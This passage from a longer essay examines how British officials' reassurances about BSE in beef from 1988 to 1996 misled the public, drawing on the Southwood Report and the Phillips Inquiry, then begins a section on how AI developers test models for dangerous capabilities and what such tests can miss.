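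Farmers were selling most of the cows sick with BSE for people to eat. The agriculture ministry recorded about 1,200 cases in 1987 and the first half of 1988, and the real number was almost certainly higher. In February 1988 officials recommended destroying the sick cows and compensating their owners, which van Zwanenberg and Millstone estimate would have cost about £1.5 million. The officials argued in private that people would otherwise hold the government responsible if BSE turned out to infect humans. The agriculture minister, John MacGregor, refused. His private secretary explained that MacGregor could not see what savings would offset the cost, and thought the policy would damage exports.

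Nobody was making any statement at this stage, so nobody was claiming that there was no evidence of harm. But people had been eating infected cattle for some time before any expert committee considered whether that was dangerous.

### The Southwood Report

The government's chief medical officer, Sir Donald Acheson, first heard of BSE in March 1988. Agriculture ministers needed his support for their decision to leave sick cattle in the food supply, but he insisted on an expert committee instead. The committee, chaired by Sir Richard Southwood of Oxford University, first met on 20 June 1988 and demanded that day that sick cattle be kept out of food. The agriculture ministry also announced that day that it would ban feeding protein from cattle and sheep to ruminants, including cattle and sheep, but pigs and poultry could still eat it.

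Southwood's working party delivered its report on 9 February 1989, and the government published it later that month. Baroness Trumpington, a junior agriculture minister, summarized it in a written parliamentary answer in Hansard. The working party thought the risk to humans appeared remote, and that it was "most unlikely that BSE will have any implications for human health". It noted that scrapie had been in Britain for over 200 years with no evidence that it had passed to people.

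That argument has more steps than it seems to:

1. People have eaten sheep with scrapie for 200 years, and there is no evidence that anyone has caught a disease from them.
2. BSE is scrapie that has got into cattle through their feed.
3. Scrapie that has passed through cattle is as harmless to people as scrapie in sheep.
4. So BSE is most unlikely to harm people.

The first step is a null result based on an enormous number of trials, which makes it much stronger than most. But doctors did not describe CJD until the 1920s, so for most of those two centuries nobody could have diagnosed a case. Even with this record, the US Department of Agriculture decided in the mid-1970s to keep sheep and goats that had scrapie or had been exposed to it out of human and animal food, partly because of a possible link with CJD.

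The other steps were much weaker. Nobody had fed scrapie to cattle to see whether they would develop BSE, so the second step was a plausible guess. The third conflicted with published experiments from 1987, which indicated that once a strain of scrapie had jumped to a new species, nobody could predict which animals it could infect next. So even if BSE had begun as scrapie, 200 years of eating mutton did not show that beef was safe. The Phillips Inquiry eventually rejected the second step. According to The Independent's *Inquiry rejects outright belief that disease is 'sheep scrapie in cattle'*, Lord Phillips said that the scrapie theory had been reassuring because scrapie does not infect humans, but that BSE was a new and more potent disease.

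Calling the risk "remote" required high confidence that BSE behaves like scrapie. Suppose that BSE certainly can't infect people if it behaves like scrapie, and has an even chance of infecting them if it doesn't. Someone who is 98% sure that it behaves like scrapie should put the risk of transmission to humans at 1%, which most people would call remote. Someone who is 80% sure should put it at 10%. Another 200 years of people eating mutton without harm would not change either figure, because the remaining risk comes entirely from the possibility that BSE is unlike scrapie. Similarly, repeating a chemical test cannot remove doubt about whether it works on the chemical in question.

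The working party saw this danger, and Trumpington's answer included its warning that "the implications would be serious" if its assessment proved incorrect. The warning was an essential part of the advice, because without it "remote" sounds like a reason not to worry. Almost everyone in Britain ate beef or food made with it, so a 1% chance that it carried a fatal disease was a good reason to pay for research and take precautions.

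Most of the same answer was reassuring, though someone who read all of it could still have found the warning. Trumpington called the risk "very remote", described the government's further measures as "extreme prudence", and said the report had made it clear that there was "no evidence of any link" between CJD and BSE. In May 1990, the parts of the agriculture minister's press release that newspapers quoted said only that experts thought the risk was remote. According to Farmers Weekly's *BSE Inquiry* (1998), Southwood's assessment remained the basis of government policy until March 1996. Southwood was partly to blame, and the Inquiry criticized him for not making the possible danger to humans clearer in the report.

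People who trusted the report may also have misread what it left out. It advised manufacturers of baby food to avoid cattle offal and thymus, and Acheson told mothers not to feed these to infants under about 18 months. It did not propose keeping the brains of apparently healthy cattle out of everyone else's food. A parent could reasonably have concluded that the scientists saw no danger for older children. But in 1996 Southwood said of a ban on all cattle brains, "We felt it was a no-goer", because the ministry already thought his proposals were pretty revolutionary. He also told the Inquiry that before the group began work, the ministry's top civil servant, Sir Derek Andrews, had said he hoped its recommendations would not increase public spending. Andrews disputed this, saying no record supported it. Whatever Andrews said, the scientists did not recommend a wider ban partly because they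 thought they could not get one, and the public had no way of knowing that.

### Why the absence of patients meant little

In February 1989 there was no evidence of a link between CJD and BSE. The most direct evidence would have been people falling ill, but too little time had passed for that to happen.

Cattle usually develop symptoms four to five years after infection. Nobody knew how long people would take, or whether they could be infected at all. The earliest confirmed case of BSE was a cow from a Sussex farm that vets examined after its death in September 1985. The first people with vCJD, the human form of the disease, began to show symptoms in late 1994, and the first known victim, 19-year-old Stephen Churchill, died in May 1995. So roughly nine years passed between the cow's death and the first patients' symptoms.

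Counting patients in 1989 was therefore very unlikely to reveal a danger to people even if there was one. Suppose someone thought there was a 10% chance that BSE could infect people and, if it could, a 2% chance that doctors would have recognized a case by then. Having seen no cases, they should have lowered the 10% to 9.8%. If there had still been no cases in 1995, when the chance of having seen one might have been 50%, they should have lowered it to about 5%. Another ten years without cases would have been fairly strong evidence that BSE could not infect people. But a minister could have used the same sentence in each of these years, and people who kept hearing it would probably have thought the evidence was building up faster than it was.

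The government did respond to this problem with a sensible precaution. Trumpington said the chief medical officer was making sure there were ways to detect any change in the pattern of CJD. But this monitoring could only give an answer years later, after many more people had eaten infected beef.

Even after doctors identified the first patients, scientists could predict little from the number of cases about how many would follow. In 1999 they still thought there might be 100 more cases or fewer, or as many as a million. So far 178 people have died. The early patients all had the same variant of a particular gene, and the first case in someone with a different variant became known only in 2016. Studies of similar diseases suggest that people with other variants can carry an infection for decades without symptoms.

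### The offal ban

In November 1989, nine months after the Southwood Report, the government introduced the offal ban, which kept the brain, spinal cord and certain other organs of cattle out of human food. One of the government's expert advisers had told officials in confidence that he had been consulting for the pet food industry and had recommended that it stop using these organs. Makers of pet food and of meat products then told the ministry that they would remove them whatever the government did. Ministers acted when they did because they did not want the industry to upstage them.

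The ban must have reduced the risk substantially, because it removed the organs that scientists thought most infectious, but it was never meant to eliminate the risk. Nobody had experimental data on which cattle organs carried the disease, and comparisons with related diseases suggested that many organs outside the ban did. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone argue that ministers chose organs that abattoirs could remove easily and that had little commercial value. Lymph nodes and peripheral nerves were almost certainly infectious but impractical to remove. The liver probably carried small amounts of the infectious agent, but it had commercial value. In February 1989 the government had relayed Acheson's advice that there was no need for concern about liver, kidney and heart, which were "extremely nutritious".

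Calves under six months old were exempt. Abattoirs did not normally split their carcasses, so removing the spinal cord would have raised costs. The exemption made sense only if cows could not pass BSE to their calves, but scientists already knew that ewes pass scrapie to their lambs.

Officials also knew of problems with meat that the ban allowed. Machines that strip the last scraps of meat from bones also pick up nerve tissue, and several people the ministry consulted had raised this danger. The minutes of a September 1989 meeting record a worry that discussing it would make it hard to deny that materials outside the ban were dangerous too, and that the meeting "agreed not to raise it". The following February, the environmental health officers who enforced the rules in slaughterhouses warned that every existing way of removing a cow's brain contaminated the meat on its head, and recommended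 cutting off the meat first. Ministers had qualms about removing the brain first, but officials persuaded them not to change the rules, because a change would fuel debate about BSE and lead to demands for further changes.

The ban also came too late for many people. By one estimate, between mid-1988, when Southwood's committee asked for sick cattle to be destroyed, and the end of 1989, people ate 30,000 infected cattle that showed no visible symptoms but were at least halfway through the average incubation period.

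The ministry gave two explanations of the ban that were hard to reconcile. It insisted that science did not require the ban, since BSE was probably as harmless as scrapie. But when anyone suggested that BSE might be harmful, it said the ban kept all potentially contaminated material out of food. If BSE was harmless, beef was safe with or without the ban, but otherwise its safety depended on the ban being complete and abattoirs following it. Shoppers needed to know which explanation the reassurance rested on. Lord Phillips complained, in remarks reported by The Independent, that the government often told people beef was safe without always explaining why.

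### The cat, the burger and the House of Commons

On 6 May 1990, according to The Telegraph (2000), vets found that a pet Siamese cat called Max had died from a brain disease similar to BSE. Newspapers reported the story within days, and Max became famous.

Max mattered because cats do not catch scrapie. If he had caught BSE from his food, then BSE could infect at least one species that scrapie could not, which would seriously weaken the argument from 200 years of scrapie. His case was the first evidence of this kind from outside a laboratory. It was far from conclusive at the time, because he might have had a rare feline disease that no vet had noticed before. But it should have made anyone who had relied on the analogy with scrapie much less sure, and later cases in other cats supported the BSE explanation.

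The chief veterinary officer, Keith Meldrum, told John Gummer, who had succeeded MacGregor as agriculture minister in 1989, that the cat had no connection with the disease in cattle. On 13 May Robert Lacey, a professor of clinical microbiology at Leeds, told the *Sunday Times* that people should not eat beef until half the country's herds had been destroyed. Two days later, Gummer's ministry issued a press release headlined "British Beef is Safe: Gummer".

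The Independent's *The unhappy legacy of a beef encounter* quotes Gummer's answer to a parliamentary question from the Conservative MP William Hague. Gummer said that British beef was "perfectly safe to eat" and that schools could go on serving it "with complete confidence". He also said that experts had concluded that the risk to humans was remote, and that the slaughter of sick cattle and the removal of offal "fully protect the public from what is a remote and theoretical risk". The columnist noticed that "perfectly safe" was inconsistent with a "remote" risk. Around the same time, after a newspaper challenged him to demonstrate his confidence, Gummer tried to persuade his four-year-old daughter, Cordelia, to eat a beefburger in front of the cameras.

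Acheson also told the public that beef was safe. Max had raised the question of whether BSE could infect species that scrapie could not, and therefore whether it might infect people. Acheson could not answer that, and he talked about beef instead. He considered beef safe only because abattoirs removed the parts that might be infectious, but he did not say so. People were asking whether the disease could infect them, so they naturally took his statement to mean that it couldn't.

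On 7 June 1990 Gummer went further in the House of Commons, claiming "clear scientific evidence" that beef from British cattle was perfectly safe. In May the government's standing expert committee, the Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee (SEAC), had told policy-makers that on present knowledge "it would not be justified to state categorically that there was no risk". SEAC had also said that insisting on zero risk was not appropriate, so it was not asking ministers to tell people to stop eating beef.

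Gummer claimed outright that beef was safe and said scientists had found it so, which went further than saying there was no evidence of harm. But no experiment supported the claim. The best available support was the analogy with scrapie, which the cat case had just weakened, and a ban that its designers expected to leave some infectious material in food.

### The edited paper

In the same year SEAC drafted a paper on the safety of beef for the chief medical officer. The draft included two caveats that bore on what Gummer was telling the public. The offal ban did not cover some edible organs that had, on rare occasions, shown low levels of infectivity, and although some people wanted an absolute guarantee of safety, no scientist could give one "at present for British (or Irish) beef".

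The draft went to the health and agriculture departments for amendments. An agriculture official then sent ministers a version and told them that "the most potentially inflammatory pieces of drafting" were gone. The passages cut included both caveats.

Ministers did not see the caveats in that paper, but they knew from the covering note that passages officials thought inflammatory had been removed, and they could have asked to see them. They also had SEAC's advice from May. So the editing does not show that ministers were unaware of the uncertainty, although it made the uncertainty easier to ignore. It also meant that what looked like an independent committee's view had been edited by the department whose policies the committee was assessing.

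A reader of the final paper would have faced the problem that Harris and colleagues studied in their experiment on references. If a committee of experts does not mention that some infectious organs are still in food, readers will naturally conclude that there are none, because the experts would know and would surely mention it. Here the experts knew and did mention it, but an editor removed the statement.

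### What nobody checked in time

The ministry spent almost £1 million on BSE research in 1988–89, according to Trumpington. The studies covered how the disease spread, whether cattle could give it to each other, and how well the infectious agent survived heat. But some of the most informative studies started very late.

A random survey of cattle brains in abattoirs would have shown how many infected cattle without symptoms were being sold as food. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone judge that it would have been fairly cheap and that the laboratories had the capacity. When they wrote, Britain had carried out only one such survey, in 1999, and it covered only cattle that were not allowed into human food. So ministers made claims about the safety of beef throughout this period without knowing how much of it came from infected cattle.

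An experiment to feed scrapie to cattle, which would have tested the second step of Southwood's argument, started only in 1996. Since cattle take four to five years to become ill, an experiment that began in 1988 would have given results by about 1993. If the cattle had stayed healthy, or had developed something unlike BSE, the reassurance based on scrapie would have lost most of its support. If they had developed BSE, the ministry would have been right about where the disease came from, but it would still not have known whether the disease had become more dangerous to people after passing from sheep to cattle.

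Until 1989, the ministry funded no research on whether cows passed BSE to their calves. Once farmers had to report the disease, the ministry also owned the brains of all infected cattle, and it was very reluctant to give samples to some of the leading American scientists in the field.

In the late 1980s no test could reliably detect BSE in a living cow before it showed symptoms, so a cow that an inspector passed as healthy could still be infected. The lack of such a test was a limit of the science, whereas officials could have started the other missing studies and didn't. But without a test, the abattoir survey was more important, because examining the brains of dead cattle was the only way to learn how many apparently healthy ones were infected.

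### From 1993 to 20 March 1996

Acheson's successor, Sir Kenneth Calman, said in 1993 and 1995 that beef was safe. The agriculture ministry had pressed him for a reassuring statement, and he seems to have had reservations about making one. The Inquiry found that he believed there was a real potential for BSE to pass to humans, which nobody would have guessed from what he said.

Calman made another statement after newspapers took up the case of Vicky Rimmer, who had fallen ill at 15 with what The Telegraph later described as vCJD. He said that nobody knew what was wrong with her, and that there was "no evidence whatsoever that BSE caused CJD" and "not the slightest evidence that eating beef or hamburgers caused CJD".

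Meanwhile, evidence of a risk to people was growing. More cats fell ill, and between 1990 and 1995 researchers gradually found that BSE did not spread between species in the way that scrapie did. Doctors in Britain, the country with the most BSE, then began to see an unusual form of CJD in exceptionally young people. The health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, was still insisting that beef was safe only months before he told the House of Commons, on 20 March 1996, that BSE had probably infected people. SEAC had concluded that food contaminated with BSE was the most likely cause of the new disease.

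### Which statements were misleading truths?

Some of the statements made to the British public about BSE over those ten years were true but misleading, while some of the most famous were not true.

| Statement | What it rested on | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| February 1989, the government: "no evidence of any link" between BSE and CJD | Too little time for patients to appear | True but incomplete |
| May 1990, Gummer: beef is "perfectly safe" and the controls "fully protect the public" | A ban meant to reduce exposure, not end it | Unsupported, and false about the controls |
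| 1990, Acheson: beef is safe | The removal of infectious offal, which he did not mention | True only because of the offal ban |
| June 1990, Gummer: "clear scientific evidence" of perfect safety | An analogy with scrapie, against SEAC's advice | False |
| 1990, Meat and Livestock Commission: only "an impossible amount" of brain and spinal cord would put anyone at risk | No known safe dose | Unsupported, and probably false |
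| 1993 and 1995, Calman: beef is safe | The offal ban, with private doubts about transmission | True only because of the offal ban |
| Calman on the Rimmer case: "no evidence whatsoever" that BSE caused CJD | No confirmed human case, but several infected cats | True only if "evidence" is read narrowly |
| 1995, Dorrell: beef is safe, in terms he could not justify | The ban, and the hope that BSE was like scrapie | Unsupported |

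The Meat and Livestock Commission, an industry body, made its claim in a video for schools. Scientists later found that less than a gram of infected material could give a cow BSE. A person might need to eat more than a cow does to be infected, but nobody knew that in 1990, and the Commission had no basis for the word "impossible".

Calling Acheson's and Calman's statements "true only because of the offal ban" is generous. It assumes that the ban worked, but in 1995 enforcement officers on surprise visits found 48% of abattoirs breaking its rules. It also assumes a relaxed meaning of "safe" that allows for a small risk. People call trains safe while knowing that passengers sometimes die on them, and a chief medical officer could honestly call beef safe in the same sense. Even SEAC did not think that ministers should aim for zero risk. This defence doesn't help Gummer, because his word "perfectly"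 rules out any remaining risk.

"Remote" was similarly ambiguous. It could mean that BSE was unlikely to infect anybody, or that any one person who ate beef was unlikely to catch it. Southwood's working party meant the first, since it went on to say that BSE was unlikely to have any implications for human health. It was wrong about that, but the second claim has held up much better. The 178 deaths in a population of nearly 60 million amount to about one person in 300,000. Nobody had grounds for confidence in such a figure in 1989, however, and ten years later forecasts still ran to a million cases.

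Calman's claim that there was "not the slightest evidence" that eating beef caused CJD is the hardest to classify. It was true if evidence means a patient whose disease doctors had traced to beef. But if evidence means anything that should raise a reasonable person's estimate of the chance that beef caused CJD, then the cats were evidence, because they made it more likely that BSE could infect species that scrapie could not. Saying that there was no evidence that BSE caused CJD would have been defensible in the narrower sense. "Not the slightest" suggests the broader sense, and Calman's own belief that BSE could pass to people suggests that he had seen some evidence of that kind.

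## What did the Phillips Inquiry conclude, and was it right?

In December 1997, the Labour government elected that May announced a public inquiry into BSE, chaired by Lord Phillips, a senior judge. He and two colleagues had to judge, "taking into account the state of knowledge at the time", how the authorities had responded up to 20 March 1996, the day the government told Parliament of the probable link. They took evidence from more than 600 witnesses and published their 16-volume report on 26 October 2000.

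The Phillips Inquiry concluded in the first volume of its report that the government did not lie to the public about BSE, because it believed the risk to people was remote. The Inquiry also concluded that the government's statements had given the impression that BSE could not pass to people, and that the campaign of reassurance was a mistake. These findings are consistent, since a government can mislead people without lying to them.

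Nick Brown, the Labour agriculture minister, summarized the Inquiry's verdict in a House of Commons debate (Hansard, 2001). He said ministers had been wrong to go beyond their officials' advice and should have stressed the importance of the protective measures instead of suggesting that BSE posed no risk. Brown had a political interest in the failings of a Conservative government, but he declined several invitations from MPs to go beyond the Inquiry's findings. When one asked whether civil servants had pressured scientists to suppress their data, he replied that Phillips had made no such finding.

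### What the Inquiry meant by "sedation"

The best-known line in the inquiry's 16-volume report is its conclusion that officials and ministers "followed an approach whose object was sedation" (volume 1, paragraph 1179). The Los Angeles Times report *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says* quoted this line alongside the government's routine assurance that there was "no evidence that BSE can be transmitted to humans".

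Taken alone, the word "sedation" suggests that ministers knew of a danger and tried to keep the public quiet. The Inquiry gave a less sinister explanation, that officials wanted to calm people they expected to become agitated for no good reason. The expert committees, the chief medical officers and the Meat and Livestock Commission shared this fear of provoking an irrational scare, which shaped what the government said about BSE.

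One official told the Inquiry that the government's approach was "leaning into the wind". The idea was that if newspapers and a few outspoken scientists were exaggerating the danger, the government could leave the public with a balanced view by leaning towards reassurance.

This defence has some merit, because a listener who hears one exaggeration in each direction may end up near the truth. But where he ends up depends on whom he trusts. Suppose the evidence justifies a 10% chance that BSE can infect people, a newspaper implies 50%, and a minister implies zero. Someone who gives the two equal weight will settle on 25%, while someone who gives the minister nine times as much weight will settle on 5%. So the approach misleads the people who trust the government most, who presumably felt most betrayed in March 1996.

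Countering public alarm with reassurance also works only if the alarm is all exaggerated. The death of Max the cat was alarming because it was evidence that BSE might spread to other species, and ministers tried just as hard to calm that alarm.

The Inquiry did not blame individuals for the overall approach. As Brown put it, Phillips listed individuals' shortcomings but attributed the disaster to institutional and political failings. Some families found this hard to accept. The parents of Victoria Lowther, an early victim of vCJD, asked through their MP why no former minister or senior official was on trial.

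The Inquiry did criticize particular statements, including Dorrell's assurance in 1995 that beef was safe, and it seems fair to separate these from the general mood in Whitehall. An official who wrote cautious, soothing press releases was doing what nearly everyone around him did. But Gummer did not have to claim "clear scientific evidence" a few weeks after the government's own committee had advised that nobody could rule out a risk.

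### How reassurance weakened the controls

The Inquiry and its critics agree that reassurance weakened the measures that were supposed to make beef safe. According to Van Zwanenberg and Millstone, once the ministry had claimed that beef was entirely safe, any new control, however cheap, invited the public to ask why it was needed and what the next one, which might be expensive, would be. The ministry could insist that its existing rules gave total protection, or it could try to eradicate the disease by slaughtering almost the whole British herd, at a cost of perhaps £12–15 billion. Any measure in between meant admitting that beef was not yet as safe as ministers had said.

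The dates of some controls fit this explanation.

| Danger | When officials heard the concern | When a full control came |
|---|---|---|
| Sick cattle sold for food | February 1988, from the ministry's own senior staff | August 1988, compulsory slaughter with compensation |
| Nerve tissue in mechanically recovered meat | September 1989, from several of the people the ministry consulted | December 1995, ban on making it from cattle backbones |
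| Brain contaminating the meat on cattle heads | February 1990, from environmental health officers | March 1996, ban on using any of the head except the tongue |

The ministry acted on sick cattle within six months, after Southwood's committee insisted. It took about six years to act on the other two dangers, although officials tightened the rules on cattle heads in the meantime.

Sir Richard Packer, the agriculture ministry's top civil servant from 1993 to 2000, calls the events that delayed the ban on mechanically recovered meat "unfortunate" in *The Politics of BSE* (Packer, 2006). He notes that the backbone was a main source of this meat and that the spinal cord was known to carry infection. Only about 5% of the recovered meat produced in 1995 came from cattle, and most came from chickens, so a ban in 1989 would probably have cost the industry little.

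The ministry's internal papers also raise a doubt about the Inquiry's account of the officials' fears, because in these cases officials were afraid that the public would reason correctly. The official who argued against new rules on removing brains warned ministers that people would go on to demand similar action on spinal cords. After that, he wrote, concern would turn to nerve trunks and lymph nodes, "which cannot be removed from carcasses". That reasoning is sound, since anyone who worries about brain tissue on head meat ought to worry about spinal cord on a steak. The minutes of the September 1989 meeting, which agreed not to raise the subject of recovered meat, record a complaint about the "illogicality of what was being done".

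The people who enforced the offal ban heard the reassurances too. A representative of the abattoir inspectors recalled getting the message that "there probably wasn't a problem anyway", which made the ban look like "a bit of window dressing". An abattoir worker who believes that BSE is harmless to people has little reason to be careful with a spinal cord. This may help explain why 48% of abattoirs were breaking the rules in 1995.

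It is uncertain how much this explains, because abattoirs might have broken the offal rules just as often if ministers had been frank about BSE. Packer describes British slaughterhouses in the 1980s and early 1990s as having poor hygiene controls in general, and Brown told the Commons that, according to Phillips, the political desire for a "culture of deregulation" had made enforcement worse. Comparing how often the same abattoirs broke the offal rules and other hygiene rules would help to separate these explanations. The 48% figure also doesn't show how much banned offal got into food.

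Reassurance also affected the search for harm. The government kept the Public Health Laboratory Service, which normally watched for new diseases in people, out of BSE policy. The Welsh chief medical officer recalled the reason as anxiety that involving it would be "tantamount to admitting the possibility of a human health risk". If a government excludes the people most likely to notice a danger, it can truthfully claim for longer that there is no evidence of one. In this case the delay was probably small, because a separate unit in Edinburgh was watching for changes in CJD, and the Inquiry thought the unit had identified the new disease about as early as anyone reasonably could.

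### The lessons on openness

From these failures, the Inquiry argued that a government needs the public's trust to be believed about risk, that it can earn trust only by being open, and that openness includes admitting uncertainty. It also said that officials should trust people to respond rationally, that advisory committees should publish their reasoning as well as their advice, and that chief medical officers should be visibly independent of the government.

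Another lesson, less obvious and probably more useful, is that officials should not play down a precaution because nobody has proved the risk. By describing its early measures as "extreme prudence", the government sounded responsible but also implied to the people carrying them out that skipping them would do no harm. Abattoir workers need to apply a precaution just as carefully when the risk is unproven.

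The Labour government said it had responded positively to all 167 of the Inquiry's recommendations. It had already created the Food Standards Agency, whose board meets in public, and Brown promised to publish the scientific advice behind his own decisions. The Liberal Democrat MP David Heath pointed out that the government had resisted amendments to its Freedom of Information Bill that would have given the public a legal right to such advice. His colleague Robert Maclennan pointed out that Brown's promise would last only while Brown was in office.

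SEAC's advice on beef on the bone, which the government banned from December 1997 to December 1999, was one improvement. The committee set out the likely consequences of several options and left the choice to ministers, who therefore could not present a political decision as a purely scientific one. But according to Just Food, Malcolm Ferguson-Smith, one of the Inquiry's three members, complained in 2001 that the people handling that year's foot-and-mouth epidemic had overlooked the Inquiry's recommendations. He feared that the report would become a "£26m doorstop".

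### Did the ministry put the meat industry first?

The Inquiry concluded that the government had been anxious to protect people's health, and that the agriculture ministry had no policy of putting producers ahead of consumers. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone find it hard to see how either conclusion fits the evidence the Inquiry itself collected.

Their best evidence comes from the first 20 months. When the chief veterinary officer first told his minister about BSE, he warned of serious implications for exports, advised against restrictions, and worried that publicity might lead to "hysterical demands for immediate, draconian Government measures". When MacGregor refused in February 1988 to pay for destroying sick cattle, partly for the sake of exports, no independent committee had yet assessed the risk to people. Ministers who spoke in 1990 could at least cite Southwood's opinion, but MacGregor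 had only the ministry vets' view that the risk was acceptably slight.

The feed ban supports the same conclusion. Officials considered banning cattle and sheep protein from all animal feed, but decided against it because pig and poultry feed was the rendering industry's main market. Meldrum, the chief veterinary officer, admitted privately that nobody knew whether pigs could become infected. For about the next six years, feed meant for pigs and poultry contaminated feed meant for cattle, which greatly prolonged the epidemic. British exports of meat and bone meal to the rest of the European Community rose from 12,553 tonnes in 1988 to 25,005 in 1989, and farmers there fed some of it to cattle. The European Commission asked Britain to stop the exports, and Britain refused.

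The government did, however, impose controls that cost the industry money, including the offal ban, which Southwood's committee had not recommended. A ministry that cared only about producers would probably not have done so, although parts of the industry were already removing offal by then. The Inquiry also rejected only the claim that the ministry had a *policy* of favouring producers, and the documents do not reveal a plan to sacrifice consumers.

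But the ministry could have favoured producers without planning to, even if everyone involved sincerely cared about public health. It had to promote farming and the food industry as well as protect people from unsafe food. Officials who believed that beef was safe would have seen no conflict between the two, since protecting sales would not harm consumers. They could then have accepted a reassuring argument quickly, because it was convenient, and asked for much better evidence before agreeing to an expensive control.

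A comparison of European countries gives this explanation some support. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone report that governments where one institution both sponsored the industry and protected consumers, as in Ireland, generally took fewer precautions than governments that gave these jobs to separate institutions, as in Austria. The comparison covers only a few countries, which differ in many other ways. Still, the pattern suggests that the Inquiry could be right about the ministry's intentions but too generous about the effect on consumers.

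The industry also suffered. The export ban of March 1996 ended a trade worth £700 million a year, and the market for British beef lost an estimated 36% of its value in 12 months. Some of that loss was unavoidable once scientists had linked beef to a fatal disease, but the total was far more than the £1.5 million that MacGregor had declined to spend on sick cattle.

### Does the mistake only look like one in hindsight?

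Packer thinks the public's picture of BSE as a story of lies and cover-ups is mostly wrong, and that the Inquiry misread some of the evidence. He had a stake in the argument because he authorized the ministry's submissions to the Inquiry, but he also knew the files.

He has a good case on the origin of the epidemic. Farmers in Britain and the United States were already feeding meat and bone meal to cattle in the 1920s, and the British government made it a compulsory ingredient of animal feed during the Second World War. He found no record of any protest. A Royal Commission did recommend minimum standards for rendering in 1979, because germs were known to spread through feed, and the incoming Conservative government dropped the resulting proposals. But the government did require from 1981 that the protein be free of salmonella, and the BSE agent can survive treatment that kills salmonella.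 Van Zwanenberg and Millstone accept that nobody knows whether the 1979 standards would have made any difference. It would be unfair to blame people in the 1970s for failing to foresee an unknown disease.

Reassurance is a different matter, because the Inquiry could compare what ministers said with what their advisers had told them at the time. Packer replies that before the March 1996 announcement hardly any qualified scientist disputed that BSE was "unlikely" to affect people. There was more doubt than this suggests: a May 1988 meeting attended by senior government advisers concluded that BSE "may be transmissible to humans", and by late 1995 a growing share of researchers were worried. Even so, a scientist could think transmission was possible but unlikely, and Packer may well be right that most did.

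Two sentences later, however, he changes "unlikely" to "not", describing the same period as one in which BSE "was believed not to pose a threat" to people. The public made the same inference from official statements, and SEAC had warned against it in May 1990.

Packer also argues that, apart from one incident in 1987, secrecy "was not an issue". He recalls that in December 1999 the Home Office drafted a speech for its Freedom of Information Bill that used BSE as the prime example of official secrecy, then removed the passage after his ministry objected. He may be right that officials rarely refused to release a document they should have released. But they knew about the danger from recovered meat and agreed not to raise it, and one of them told ministers that someone had cut the "inflammatory" passages from a scientific paper. According to Brown's summary of the Inquiry's findings, ministers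 also knew from February 1988 that civil servants were concerned about a possible link with human health, but did not tell the public.

The advice ministers had in 1990 was enough to show that the campaign of reassurance was a mistake, though hindsight shows how much harm it did. The Inquiry gave the hindsight objection some support by saying it was "now clear" that the campaign had been a mistake. If BSE had turned out to be harmless to people, nobody would have felt betrayed, and there would probably have been no inquiry. But Gummer would still have claimed scientific evidence that did not exist, and abattoirs would still have been neglecting rules that everyone had good reason to follow.

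### The death toll and the forecasts

Another objection is that the danger turned out to be small. When the Commons debated the Inquiry in February 2001, 86 people had died of vCJD and doctors knew of eight more living with it. Brown refused to forecast how many would follow. The eventual toll of 178 is very close to the bottom of the range scientists gave in 1999. Critics conclude that the alarm and some of the precautions were excessive.

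The toll shows that the highest forecasts were far too high, but not how many people the offal ban saved, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. SEAC thought the first victims had probably caught the disease before the ban, when people were eating brain and spinal cord from large numbers of infected cattle. If that much exposure led to so few deaths, people must be harder to infect than assumed in the worst forecasts, and the ban may have prevented fewer deaths than its supporters hoped. But the ban was cheap, and in 1989 nobody knew how hard people were to infect.

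The critics have a better case against the measures that followed March 1996. Agricultural departments expected to spend £4.2 billion on BSE between 1996 and 2001, mostly to compensate businesses and to keep cattle over 30 months old out of food. About 40 plants that specialized in cutting meat from cattle heads lost their trade without compensation. If a government will spend £1 million to prevent one death, spending £4.2 billion is justified if it prevents 4,200 deaths or offers a 10% chance of preventing 42,000. With forecasts as high as a million deaths, such a chance might have seemed plausible. However, much of the exposure had already happened, and later controls could not protect people who had eaten infected beef in the 1980s.

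Besides protecting health, the government had to persuade its own citizens and the rest of Europe that British beef was safe, at a time when few people had reason to believe its assurances. Some of the £4.2 billion was probably spent on restoring their confidence.

The Inquiry criticized ministers for what they had told the public, and its verdict did not depend on the size of the death toll. It covered events up to 20 March 1996, before the most expensive precautions began. A minister who had said in 1990 that BSE might infect people but would probably kill few could fairly cite today's toll of 178, but Gummer had said that the controls "fully protect the public".

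## How do AI developers test for dangerous capabilities, and what can the tests miss?

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous capabilities before release, whereas British ministers called beef safe for years before their officials ran the experiments that could have shown otherwise. A dangerous-capability evaluation checks whether a model could help someone cause severe harm, or cause it on its own, for example by designing a biological weapon or attacking computer networks. As with the food additive, how much a null result should reassure anyone depends on the test's sensitivity.

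Testing usually has seven steps, though the details vary by developer. Suppose a company worries that its model could teach an untrained person to make a dangerous virus.

1. The company describes the harm it fears: a novice makes and releases a virus with the model's help.
2. It sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it has said it will add safeguards, such as filters and limits on access.
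3. Testers choose substitute tasks, because they can't ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus. They might use exam questions about virology, or laboratory work with a harmless virus.
4. They try to get the model to perform as well as it can on these tasks, which is called elicitation.
5. They score the results.
6. Somebody judges whether the scores mean that the model has reached the threshold.
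7. The company publishes the conclusion, often as a sentence or two in a system card, the report on tests, risks and safeguards that comes out with the model.

Testing can miss a dangerous model at any of the first six steps, and the published sentence may be the same whether or not this happened.

### Choosing what to test

Testers can't look for a harm that nobody has imagined. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that a model learns from far more varied material than any person reads, so it might find ways to cause harm that its testers never considered. They also criticize testing for a milder ability that should appear before the dangerous one. A developer might look for simple hacking skills and assume that the model can't do serious hacking until it has them. The test gives no warning if both abilities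 appear in the same model, or if the dangerous one appears between two rounds of tests.

Substitute tasks can mislead in either direction. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on two simulated corporate networks that it calls cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", involves a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with access. A model that succeeds there might still fail against a bank. But failure on this easier task is informative, because a model that can't take over an undefended network is unlikely to take over a defended one. An exam is a worse substitute for laboratory work, since passing it doesn't require manual skill.

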